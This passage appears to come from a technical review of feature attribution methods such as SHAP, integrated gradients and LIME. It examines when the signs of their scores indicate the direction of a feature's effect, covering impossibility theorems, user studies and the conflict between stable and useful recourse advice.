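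Products cause a different problem when the baseline is zero or the features average zero. Kumar and colleagues consider the product of d independent features, each with mean 0. If any feature is absent, the expected product is 0, so the last feature to join gets credit for the entire output. Each feature is last in the same share of orderings, so each gets the output divided by d. With two features at (10, 0.1), both get 0.5, even though adding 0.1 to the first raises the output by 0.01 and adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 1. At (2, −3), both get −3, even though raising the first feature lowers the output and raising the second increases it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the scores give no information about which changes would move the prediction most.

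In this example, dividing each score by the feature's value gives the gradient divided by d, which has the right sign and ranks the features correctly. But the user would have to know that the features average zero. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give the same scores with a baseline of zeros.

Conditional SHAP can break the rule even for a linear model, because a feature's score also reflects its statistical dependence on other features. Sundararajan and Najmi use the output 100x + y and three equally likely cases of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average output is 67.3. Since y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, learning that y is 0 raises the expected output to 100. As a result, y gets a score of about +16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1), so its higher value gets the lower score even though the output always rises with y.

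In another of their examples, a feature that the model ignores gets the same score as the only feature it uses. This violates Definition 1, which allows a nonzero score only if the output changes. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models that show the opposite error, in which SHAP scores based on expected values are zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for the others.

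### What the axioms guarantee

Baseline Shapley satisfies Demand Monotonicity. If the function never falls as feature i rises, raising xᵢ never lowers the first term in each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The second term uses the baseline value x′ᵢ and stays the same, so feature i's score never falls.

Integrated gradients can violate it, because raising one feature moves the whole path. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, uses the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0), where the function is taken to be 0. For positive inputs, it always rises with x₁. Holding x₂ at 1 and raising x₁ from 1 to 3 gives:

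| x₁ | Output | Integrated gradients, x₁ | Integrated gradients, x₂ | Baseline Shapley, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

The slope in x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which is constant along any straight line from the origin. On the line to (1, 1) the slope is 1/4, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 × 1/4 = 1/4. On the line to (3, 1) it is 1/16, so x₁ gets 3 × 1/16 = 3/16. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 therefore lowers its own score and more than doubles the score of x₂, even though x₂ stays at 1. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ half of its effect when x₂ is 1 plus half of its effect when x₂ is 0, which is zero, so its score rises with x₁.

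The sign is positive in all of these cases. Chen therefore proposes a weaker condition, average individual monotonicity, which requires only that the score is not negative when the function never decreases as the feature increases and the input is at or above the baseline. Both methods satisfy this, as the rule for monotone classifiers already implies. Chen also argues that every method with Demand Monotonicity satisfies the weaker condition, but this requires the extra assumption that a feature at its baseline value gets a score of zero, which is true for both methods.

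Chen doubts that Demand Monotonicity is always necessary. To explain how an increase in one feature changed a person's prediction, we can use the person's own earlier record as the baseline. The weaker condition then guarantees that the increase doesn't get a negative score. This seems better than comparing two scores that both use some third case as the baseline, because if nothing else has changed, the score is the difference between the new and old predictions.

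*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) extends the weaker condition to words, which have no numerical order. If the input's word gives at least as high an output as the baseline's word in every context, its score must not be negative. Baseline Shapley satisfies this version too. In the paper's example, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1 gives 0.94 to a sentence in which a company reports strong earnings for the quarter, and −0.04 to a neutral baseline sentence about a financial statement for the year. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05, and the phrase about the quarter −0.02. Because a word can't be increased slightly, the natural way to read these scores is as a comparison with the baseline.

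For numerical features, this version of the condition also covers classifiers whose output changes direction between the baseline and the input, but integrated gradients can fail it for such classifiers. One example is x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 makes no difference at any value of x₂, so Baseline Shapley gives x₁ a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives it −1/6, because the output falls with x₁ in the second half of the path, where x₂ is larger. The sign of a Baseline Shapley score depends on the difference in output between a feature's baseline and input values, averaged over settings of the other features, while the sign of an integrated gradients score also depends on how the output changes between those values.

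Baseline Shapley satisfies all six axioms listed in *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024): completeness, linearity, Dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and Demand Monotonicity. Integrated gradients satisfies all of them except Demand Monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the five axioms other than completeness.

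One of the axioms, affine scale invariance, is incompatible with locally faithful signs. It requires a feature's score to stay the same when the feature's units or zero point change, as when temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both papers also allow the scale to be reversed. A bank could record a debt of 10 as a balance of −10, and the axiom requires the same score for both. But the probability of repayment falls as debt rises and increases with the balance, so locally faithful scores would need opposite signs. A method that satisfies both the axiom and Definition 1 can therefore give only zeros. The axiom makes sense for scores that compare an applicant with a baseline, since recording a debt as a negative balance doesn't change that comparison, but not for scores that give a direction of change.

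### Do SHAP scores match the weights?

Potyka and colleagues tested whether attribution methods recover the weights of logistic regression models. They used three datasets with continuous features: diabetes diagnoses (8 features), measurements of real and forged banknotes (4 features in the published scores), and cell measurements from breast masses (30 features). For each test case, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the weights and the attribution scores, which is 1 if both rank the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

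They then trained neural networks with five hidden layers on the same data and used the gradient as the reference, because these networks have no single set of weights to compare with. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested SILO, which fits a linear model to training cases that a random forest treats as similar to the input.

| Model and dataset | SILO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
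| Logistic regression, banknotes | 0.975 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Logistic regression, breast masses | 0.378 | 0.986 | 0.272 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.868 | 0.905 | 0.256 |
| Neural network, banknotes | 0.640 | 0.837 | 0.260 |
| Neural network, breast masses | 0.293 | 0.938 | 0.297 |

Gradient scores had a correlation of 1.000 with the logistic regression weights on every dataset, because they are the weights multiplied by φ′(z).

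For the first test case in the breast data, SHAP scores also differ in sign from the weights for 20 of the 30 features. SILO scores differ in sign for 10 features, and LIME scores for one, whose weight is close to zero. In the first diabetes case, body mass index has the second-largest weight, 2.855, but a SHAP score of −0.006.

Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all. They say its scores look quite random and suspect that sampling is the cause, because Shapley values were designed for discrete problems. Trying other settings didn't help.

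The low correlations have a simpler explanation. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues derive that the SHAP score is

sᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − the mean of feature i),

where wᵢ is the weight. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) likewise finds that each score in this case depends only on its own feature. The log-odds of logistic regression are linear, so the formula applies to them. It has a clear meaning for continuous features and requires no sampling. A negative score for body mass index is what one would expect for a patient whose index is below the average.

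Exact scores of this kind may rank features differently from the weights. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1. If a person's features are all one unit above the mean, the scores are also 3, 2 and 1, and their rank correlation with the weights is 1. If the features deviate from the mean by −1, 0.5 and 2, the scores are −3, 1 and 2, and the rank correlation is −1. When the data are symmetric around the mean, every set of deviations is as likely as its negative, which reverses the order of the scores. The average correlation is therefore zero, even though the scores are exact.

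Real data aren't perfectly symmetric, and the published SHAP scores appear to be for probabilities, where the formula holds only roughly. Even so, correlations between −0.073 and 0.272 are about what correctly computed SHAP scores should produce. That would also explain why changing the settings didn't help. The experiment can't separate this explanation from sampling error, but it could if SHAP were computed on the log-odds and each score were divided by the feature's deviation from its mean, then compared with the feature's weight. After that division, exact scores would match the weights perfectly.

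LIME's high correlations may not hold under its default settings. Its nearly perfect agreement with the weights suggests that Potyka and colleagues ran it without the default bins. Those bins can reverse a score's sign even for a linear model.

They are right that SHAP's signs are unfaithful under Definition 1, even for logistic regression, but probably wrong that the scores are noise. For the neural networks, they acknowledge that a low correlation with the gradient is hard to interpret, and that whether scores should represent the gradient is a philosophical question.

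Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) found a similar gap in much larger networks. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, they trained three networks with 2,162 inputs to predict Pacific sea temperatures ten months ahead. For one extreme El Niño, they treated each explanation as a direction in which to change the inputs, and measured how strongly a small step in that direction would affect the forecast. The gradient scores 1 by construction. Integrated gradients scored between 0.16 and 0.41, and GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, scored between 0.14 and 0.52. A random direction would score about 0.02, so the explanations were related to the gradient, though not closely. The score is the same whether the step raises or lowers the forecast, so it can't show how many signs were wrong.

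For the output x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of +1. Each score is correct as a share of the output, which is 2. The second feature's score is positive because the feature is below its baseline, even though raising it lowers the output. Someone who took the two positive scores as advice and raised both features by the same amount would leave the output unchanged.

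## What the sign of a score allows a reader to infer

For a monotone classifier and a single baseline, a reader can recover the direction of a feature's effect by dividing its SHAP or integrated gradients score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, which may change direction, no rule that uses only such scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

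### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j moves by at most δ from its value at the input, with the other features fixed. Call "it rises" the null hypothesis, H₀, and "it falls" the alternative, H₁. For Bilodeau and colleagues, a test is any rule that uses the scores to set the probability of rejecting H₀. The rule can be as simple as "reject if the score is negative" or much more complex, and it can also use the input, the baseline and δ.

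They rate a test by how it does on the models that suit it least:

- *Specificity* is the lowest probability of keeping H₀ among all models for which H₀ is true.
- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of rejecting H₀ among all models for which H₁ is true.

If a reader ignores the scores, their specificity and sensitivity add up to exactly 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting H₀ gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. A test is therefore useful only if its specificity and sensitivity add up to more than 1.

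Theorem 3.3 is about attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a model of the form f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ), they leave only one possible score for feature j:

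sⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. Part of the baseline has to lie outside the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. And for any two behaviours that the reader wants to tell apart, such as a line that rises and a line that falls, the class of possible models has to include models that behave that way inside the interval and continue in straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, because they can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function. Under these assumptions, every test satisfies

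specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

### Bending the model far from the input

The proof changes the model outside the interval the reader asked about. In this example, the bank's applicant earns 40, the only baseline is a reference applicant who earns 60, and the log-odds of repayment depend only on income. The reader asks about incomes from 30 to 50. All four models below have log-odds of 0 at an income of 40.

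| Slope up to 50 | Slope above 50 | Log-odds at 60 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04 | −0.14 | −1 | +1 |
| −0.04 | −0.06 | −1 | +1 |
| +0.04 | +0.06 | +1 | −1 |
| −0.04 | +0.14 | +1 | −1 |

The models in the top two rows give the applicant the same prediction and the same score, although more income helps under one and hurts under the other. A test can't distinguish them, so it rejects H₀ with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, which proves the inequality.

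The obvious rule, that a positive score means "rising", is wrong about both models in the middle rows, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0, worse than a coin toss. The first and third models behave identically between 30 and 50 but get opposite scores. In general, whatever the model does inside the interval, we can produce any score by choosing the slope outside it.

A curve has less room to offset its local direction elsewhere when the model outputs a probability instead of log-odds, because a steep enough line soon goes below 0 or above 1. With a single reference applicant, a reader still can't infer from the score whether the probability rises or falls with income near the applicant. If the reference income is 60, a rising curve and a falling curve can both return to the applicant's own probability there, and income then gets a score of zero from both. But if nearly all the background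 data lie inside the interval around the applicant's income, the few cases outside it may not shift the average enough to cancel the local effect, and the score could then be informative.

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that an explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood. Here the explanation fails in the neighbourhood the reader asked about, and this can happen at any input.

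A reader also can't infer from a score of zero that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both calculations are correct, but raising x₁ from its input value raises the output whichever baseline is used.

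Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Their theorem doesn't cover this example, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. The study's inference is still unsafe, because a rule can help in some combinations and hurt in others, and these effects can average to zero.

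### Simple models and small changes

Specificity and sensitivity depend on the worst model in the class. Proposition 3.10 is about how often the sign is wrong on average, for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where n is fixed and at least 2 and a follows a standard normal distribution. According to the proposition, if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have different signs with a probability between 25% and 50%.

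The slope at 1 is na − 1, so the output is rising there if a is above 1/n. By completeness, the score is

a(1 − m) − (1 − b),

where m is the baseline average of xⁿ and b is the baseline average of x. The proof leaves out b, so it works only if b is 0. In that case, the score is positive only if a is above 1/(1 − m), which is more than 2. For every a between 1/2 and 2, the output is therefore rising while the score is negative. A standard normal variable falls in that range 28.6% of the time.

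For other baselines, the proposition can fail. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, m is 0.81, as required, but the signs differ for fewer than 1% of the models. Moving the baseline to −0.9 leaves m unchanged, but the signs then differ for about 31%. The curve ax² − x turns at 1/(2a). For models rising at the input, this point always lies between −0.9 and 1, but rarely between 0.9 and 1. So even in this simple class, the reliability of the sign depends mainly on whether the model turns between the baseline and the input.

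Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result for gradients, Proposition 3.5, which concerns testing whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. Under H₀, moving the feature by up to δ changes the output by at most δε/2, and under H₁ it changes the output by more than δε. For every ε there is a δ at which a test based on the gradient makes no mistakes. SHAP and integrated gradients still can't guarantee anything better than guessing, however small δ is, because they also depend on what the model does at the baseline.

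The proof picks δ for one model at a time, but the proposition requires a single δ for the whole class. If the class contains every differentiable function, no such δ exists. A constant function and Kv² both have a gradient of 0 at v = 0, but if K is large enough, Kv² changes by more than δε within a distance of δ.

Limiting the curvature fixes this. If every model's second derivative is at most K in absolute value, δ = ε/(2K) works for all of them, and the reader only has to check whether the slope is steeper than 3ε/4.

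### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested the methods on five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations and the ages of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten.

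In the direction task, the correct answer was "up" if the average output was higher for raised feature values than for lowered ones, and the test answered "up" if the score was above a threshold. In the sensitivity task, the test used the size of the score to identify features whose changes made the output vary unusually widely. For both tasks, 40 thresholds were tried, and the true positive rate was plotted against the false positive rate.

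SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but in many other cases they didn't beat it. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Results were similar whether the features were moved by 1% of their range, 50%, or amounts in between.

These results fit the theorem, but SHAP would do badly on the direction task even if the networks never changed direction. The test compares the raw score with a threshold, without dividing it by the difference between the feature and its baseline. Even for a linear model, a SHAP score has the wrong sign whenever the feature is below its mean. If the data are symmetric, the test does no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues say that all the methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly,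 but for SHAP this is true only after the division.

This probably also explains why the baseline mattered for integrated gradients. A baseline of zeros, which is the mean of the rescaled tabular data, generally did worse than one made of each feature's minimum. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline a monotone network would pass the direction task, apart from scores of exactly zero. Integrated gradients was often close to chance with this baseline too, which is better evidence that the networks change direction. The images are harder to interpret because a black pixel has the same value as the black baseline, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero whatever the network does.

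LIME may also have been at a disadvantage, because the paper defines it as fitting a linear function with no constant term. A model whose output is always 0.7 would then get scores of about +0.23 and −0.23 at the input (1, −1), although neither feature affects the output.

A result close to guessing can mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test couldn't have detected correct ones. Near-zero results on ordinary text are ambiguous in the same way in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, so it adds edited sentences for which the direction of the change is known, and first checks that the language model's output moves in that direction. Bilodeau and colleagues could have used logistic regression for the same purpose.

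### Are trained models simpler than the theorem allows?

Theorem 3.3 gives no guarantee across a class of models, but a bank uses only one, and training may favour simple ones. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out. They suspect that gradients did better on tabular data because the networks had learnt fairly simple functions.

However, the models in the proof are fairly simple. In the income example, the first model rises to 50 and then falls, and the fitted curves for blood sodium and blood pressure also change direction at least once. A reader can infer the direction from a baseline score only if the model is simpler than these.

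Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much simplicity is enough. Their reader starts with a class of models that could be in use and rules out those whose prediction at the input differs from the observed one, then uses the explanation to rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, this second step reduces the number of possible label patterns on a random sample of other inputs.

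By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when all the possible models have small slopes and curvatures, and SHAP does when the trees are shallow. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. Günther and colleagues therefore blame the complexity of the models rather than the explanation methods.

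Gradients lose their advantage over SHAP here because the question is about randomly sampled inputs. The sign of a nonzero gradient shows whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases by a small enough amount, but a random sample is unlikely to contain an input that close, and a differentiable function can rise and fall arbitrarily between the original input and the sampled ones.

If curvature is limited, a baseline score alone can also show whether increasing a feature helps. Suppose income is the only feature, the applicant earns 40 thousand dollars, and the baseline is 60 thousand. Suppose also that the slope of the log-odds changes by at most 0.002 for each thousand dollars of income. Between 40 and 60, the curve can then move away from its tangent at 40 by at most 0.002 × 20²/2 = 0.4. If the applicant's score is −0.8, the log-odds rise by 0.8 between 40 and 60. The slope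 at 40 is therefore at least (0.8 − 0.4)/20 = 0.02, so more income helps. With a score of −0.3, this lower bound would be negative, and the slope could have either sign.

The applicant would need to know the limit, which a SHAP score doesn't include. A ReLU network has no such limit if its slope jumps at kinks, but one could still measure how much the slope changes over a given range.

Experience with models trained on similar data may not help much either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that almost equally accurate models can rank strongly correlated features in opposite orders. Retraining with a different random seed can therefore change a ranking that is faithful to each model and has no ties. According to the paper, SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly. The result is about rankings rather than signs, but it suggests that a reader can't safely infer the missing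 information from other models.

### What people infer

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* tested whether people notice when an explanation leaves a question open. The 200 participants, all in the UK, mostly had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four kinds of explanation, either for logistic regression models or for decision trees that predict the risk of a disease:

- a bar chart of feature importance;
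- a plot of how the prediction varies with two features;
- a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to the case that would reverse the prediction;
- the model itself.

For each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation was enough to determine whether one statement was true or false, but not the other.

| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
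|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Plot of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the study's regression. Choosing at random would give 33%.

For feature importance, the open statement in the logistic regression version was "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk of having Diabetes". The decision tree version had age in place of insulin. Participants who got the open statement wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Participants who did well on the settled statements were no better at the open ones.

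The importance chart had no plus or minus signs, so the participants can't have misread one. They supplied a direction themselves, and some may have relied on the common knowledge that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. The wrong answers include both "true" and "false", so the 80% didn't all accept the statement.

The later study by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi is more direct evidence, because its participants saw signed scores and usually did not notice that the scores left a question unanswered. Together, the two studies suggest that most people without training will infer a direction from feature scores whether or not the explanation gives one.

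People with technical training also struggle. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science explanations of a model that sorts Boston apartments into three price classes. Participants in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Each participant studied three cases explained by either LIME or SHAP, then answered questions about new cases.

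When asked what the model would predict, SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 answers and LIME users in 20 of 48. Guessing among the three classes would give about 15 and 16 right answers. The test was hard because the model had misclassified these cases. Users also had to say whether the value of one feature pushed the prediction towards a class or away from it. Of the 22 SHAP users, 14 answered wrongly and 4 said they didn't know. Of the 24 LIME users, 8 answered wrongly and 6 said they didn't know.

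Jalali and colleagues noticed that SHAP users had trouble finding the value at which a feature starts to raise the probability of a class. LIME's charts helped with this by giving a range for each feature, such as 0.26 to 0.36. A SHAP score for one case does not include this threshold, so a reader who applies its sign to another case has to guess where the direction changes.

The participants did better after they also saw explanations of misclassified cases and of counterfactuals. Correct predictions rose to 23 of 44 for SHAP and 31 of 48 for LIME. However, the questions and test cases were the same as before, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

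Better charts may not solve the problem. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of SHAP chart in two experiments with 546 participants. Plain bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which stack the scores to show how they add up to the prediction, and force plots seemed to do worse. The questions covered the sizes of the scores, their signs and the way they add up. Someone could answer all of these correctly and still be wrong about what happens when a feature changes. The paper does note that a small change to an important feature affects the output if the scores come from LIME, but not always if they come from SHAP. The claim about LIME is unreliable when LIME uses its default bins.

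In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts SHAP and other explanations of a credit decision, and analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged an explanation's compliance with European data protection law largely by whether it would help an applicant exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

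## Using scores as advice on how to change a decision

People who get an unwelcome decision often want to know what they could change to get a different one. *Recourse* is a change within their power that would lead to a different decision.

Suppose the classifier φ(x²) accepts any applicant whose probability is above 0.7, which requires x to be above 0.92 or below −0.92. Someone at −0.5 can succeed by lowering x by just over 0.42 or raising it by just over 1.42. Their gradient score is −0.25, which indicates only the decrease. That is the smaller change, but it doesn't help someone who can raise x but can't lower it. At 0 the gradient score is zero and indicates neither direction, although a change of just over 0.92 either way would work.

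### Recourse sensitivity

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the scores as a direction in which to move. A plus means "raise this feature" and a minus means "lower it". Three things describe what the person wants and can do:

- a utility function u(x, y), which gives the value to the person of moving from x to y, and a threshold τ that this value has to reach;
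- a reach δ, the largest distance the person can move;
- a set C(x) of permitted changes, which can rule out a change of age, for example.

If the person wants a particular decision, the utility can be f(y), the model's output at y. If they want to raise a credit score by a certain amount, the utility is f(y) − f(x). For a percentage increase, it is f(y)/f(x).

An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a satisfactory point lies within reach, moving some distance in the direction of the scores leads to one. Any direction that leads to a satisfactory point counts, even if another would require a smaller move, and the overall size of the scores doesn't matter. If no satisfactory point is within reach, the scores can be anything. But all-zero scores are wrong for anyone who is dissatisfied and has a satisfactory point within reach.

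In the example, someone at −0.5 with a reach of 1 needs a negative score. With a reach of 2, either sign will do.

A method can always meet this requirement by finding the nearest satisfactory input, called a counterfactual explanation, and using the change needed to reach it as the scores. The harder question is whether a recourse-sensitive method can also be robust. Fokkema and colleagues call a method robust if its scores vary continuously with the input. Some researchers also want a limit on how fast the scores can change, which only a continuous method can satisfy.

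### Why the advice has to jump

The paper's main theorem shows that for some continuous models, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. This holds for any positive reach and almost any goal, provided that the utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, and that some output leaves the person dissatisfied while another would satisfy them. The permitted changes must also include a straight line longer than the reach. The theorem covers every attribution method, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only complete and linear ones.

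The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2.

1. Moving left by the full 2 changes the output by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x. This is at least 1 when x is at most 0.75. If the full move isn't enough, no shorter move to the left is either. So recourse lies to the left exactly when x ≤ 0.75.
2. By symmetry, recourse lies to the right exactly when x ≥ −0.75.
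3. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the score has to be negative. Above 0.75 it has to be positive.
4. A continuous score can't get from negative to positive without being zero somewhere, and this has to happen between −0.75 and 0.75.
5. Everyone in that interval can succeed in both directions, so recourse sensitivity forbids a zero there.

The general proof replaces x² with a curve that is flat in the middle and has a different constant value on both sides. The curve's width depends on the person's reach, so that only one direction works near each edge of the flat part, while both work in the centre.

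For the classifier that accepts when φ(x²) is above 0.7, the conflict depends on how far people can move:

| Reach | Rejected applicants | A continuous, recourse-sensitive score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.92 | Those near 0 can't succeed | Exists, for example x itself |
| Between 0.92 and 1.84 | All can succeed, but some in only one direction | Impossible |
| Above 1.84 | All can succeed in both directions | Exists, for example −1 for everyone |

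The last row shows how weak the definition's requirement is. Someone at 0.9 could get in by raising x by just over 0.02, but following the constant score would mean lowering x by 1.82. Fokkema and colleagues find the same pattern for a model with two features that separates the inside of a circle of radius 1 from the outside. If people can change both features freely, the conflict arises only when their reach is at least 1 and less than 2.

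### Counterexamples for popular methods

For f(x) = x², the noise that SmoothGrad adds cancels out, so the score is exactly 2x for any noise width. This score is continuous, so by the theorem it must fail somewhere, and it fails at x = 0. A person at that point could raise the output by either increasing or decreasing x, but the score there is zero.

Integrated gradients can fail for many more people. Let f(x) = exp(−x²), with a baseline of 0, and suppose each person wants to halve the output and can change x by at most 1. By completeness, the score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0, so people who use its sign as a direction all move left. This lowers the output for those at negative x, but those at positive x have to cross the peak first, and the advice fails for everyone above about 0.15. Moving against the score would only shift the failure to the other side, because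 the score has the same sign on both sides of the peak.

Counterfactual explanations provide recourse but violate continuity. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are. No choice of advice at the centre can make the explanation continuous there.

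Fokkema and colleagues also tested several methods on profile pictures. They made 53 grey-scale versions of a user icon with different contrasts between the person and the background, and labelled each by hand as acceptable or not. Their classifier squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is at least 5,961. This threshold corresponds to a difference of about 77 brightness levels, and the classifier reproduces all the labels.

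The paper shows two rejected pictures that would both pass with a darker background. For the first, the gradient methods and LIME with automatically chosen image segments point towards higher contrast, but SHAP and LIME with the person and the background as segments do not. For the second, every method gives all pixels the same score, which is large and positive for LIME with the two manual segments, slightly negative for SHAP, and zero for the rest. Following such scores brightens or darkens the whole picture evenly, which leaves the contrast unchanged. The gradient of this classifier is zero only when the person and the background are equally bright on average, so the second picture is at the bottom of the parabola, like an applicant at x = 0.

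### When stable advice is possible

For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition. Each person who has a successful option gets one of three pieces of advice: lower the feature, raise it or leave it alone. A continuous recourse-sensitive score exists if and only if we can choose among the successful options so that

- the inputs with the advice "lower" and those with the advice "raise" don't touch, meaning that no input in either group is a limit of inputs in the other;
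- no input in these two groups is a limit of inputs with the advice "leave it alone".

The score must pass through zero as it changes from negative to positive, so zero must be acceptable for some inputs in between.

Whether a change of direction in the classifier prevents stable advice therefore depends on whether it forms a peak or a valley. Suppose a medical trial accepts patients with a systolic blood pressure between 110 and 140, and the probability behind the decision rises up to the middle of that range and then falls. No single sign can describe this curve globally, but the advice can still be stable: patients below 110 should raise their pressure, patients above 140 should lower it, and those in between should change nothing. Only a valley prevents stable advice, because the people who need advice are then in the middle, with accepted values on both sides.

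With several features, scores can be both useful and stable if the model is continuous, the accepted region is *convex* and people can change all features freely. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted point, which moves continuously as the input does, so the change needed to reach that point provides such scores. Logistic regression is continuous, and its accepted region is convex because it consists of all inputs on one side of a flat boundary.

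The freedom to change all features is essential. Suppose the classifier accepts the inside of a circle of radius 1, which is convex, but people can change only one feature, by at most 0.2. Someone at (1.1, 0) has to lower x₁, and someone at (0, 1.1) has to lower x₂. Along the arc of radius 1.1 between them, at least one of these changes always works. The advice has to switch from one feature to the other somewhere on the arc, and it can't switch gradually. Mixed advice would change both features, and a score of zero for both would leave someone who has recourse without advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for every positive limit on the size of the change.

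### Stable advice or useful advice

Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability before recourse, because this kind of explanation is meant to help people change the decision. Stability matters partly for fairness. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, point out that similar applicants expect similar explanations, and that someone could manipulate an unstable method to give certain groups better advice. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) notes that whether stability is desirable can depend on the application. In a study of how climate change affects sea turtles, for example, one may want explanations that respond to small changes in temperature.

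The shortest route to acceptance is to decrease x for a person at −0.01 and to increase it for a person at 0.01, even though φ(x²) hardly changes near 0 and gives both people the same probability. So it doesn't help here to require stable scores only where the model is stable, as Potyka and colleagues would.

The unfairness may be smaller than it looks, however, because both of these people have to change x by about 0.91. Leofante and Potyka prove more generally that, for any ordinary measure of distance, two rejected applicants' distances to their nearest accepted points can't differ by more than the distance between the applicants. So similar applicants face similar amounts of change even when their advice is completely different. This is reassuring only if distance measures difficulty well, and lowering a feature may be much harder than raising it.

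When people want a particular decision and can move freely, the advice jumps at inputs with more than one nearest accepted point. These inputs have a total volume of zero, so a randomly chosen applicant will almost never be at one of them. But everyone near such an input can find a very similar person with very different advice. If the advice switches at x = 0 and measurements of x can be off by 0.05, anyone within 0.05 of the switch may get either version. Fokkema and colleagues add that, in extreme cases, every possible input could be close to a jump.

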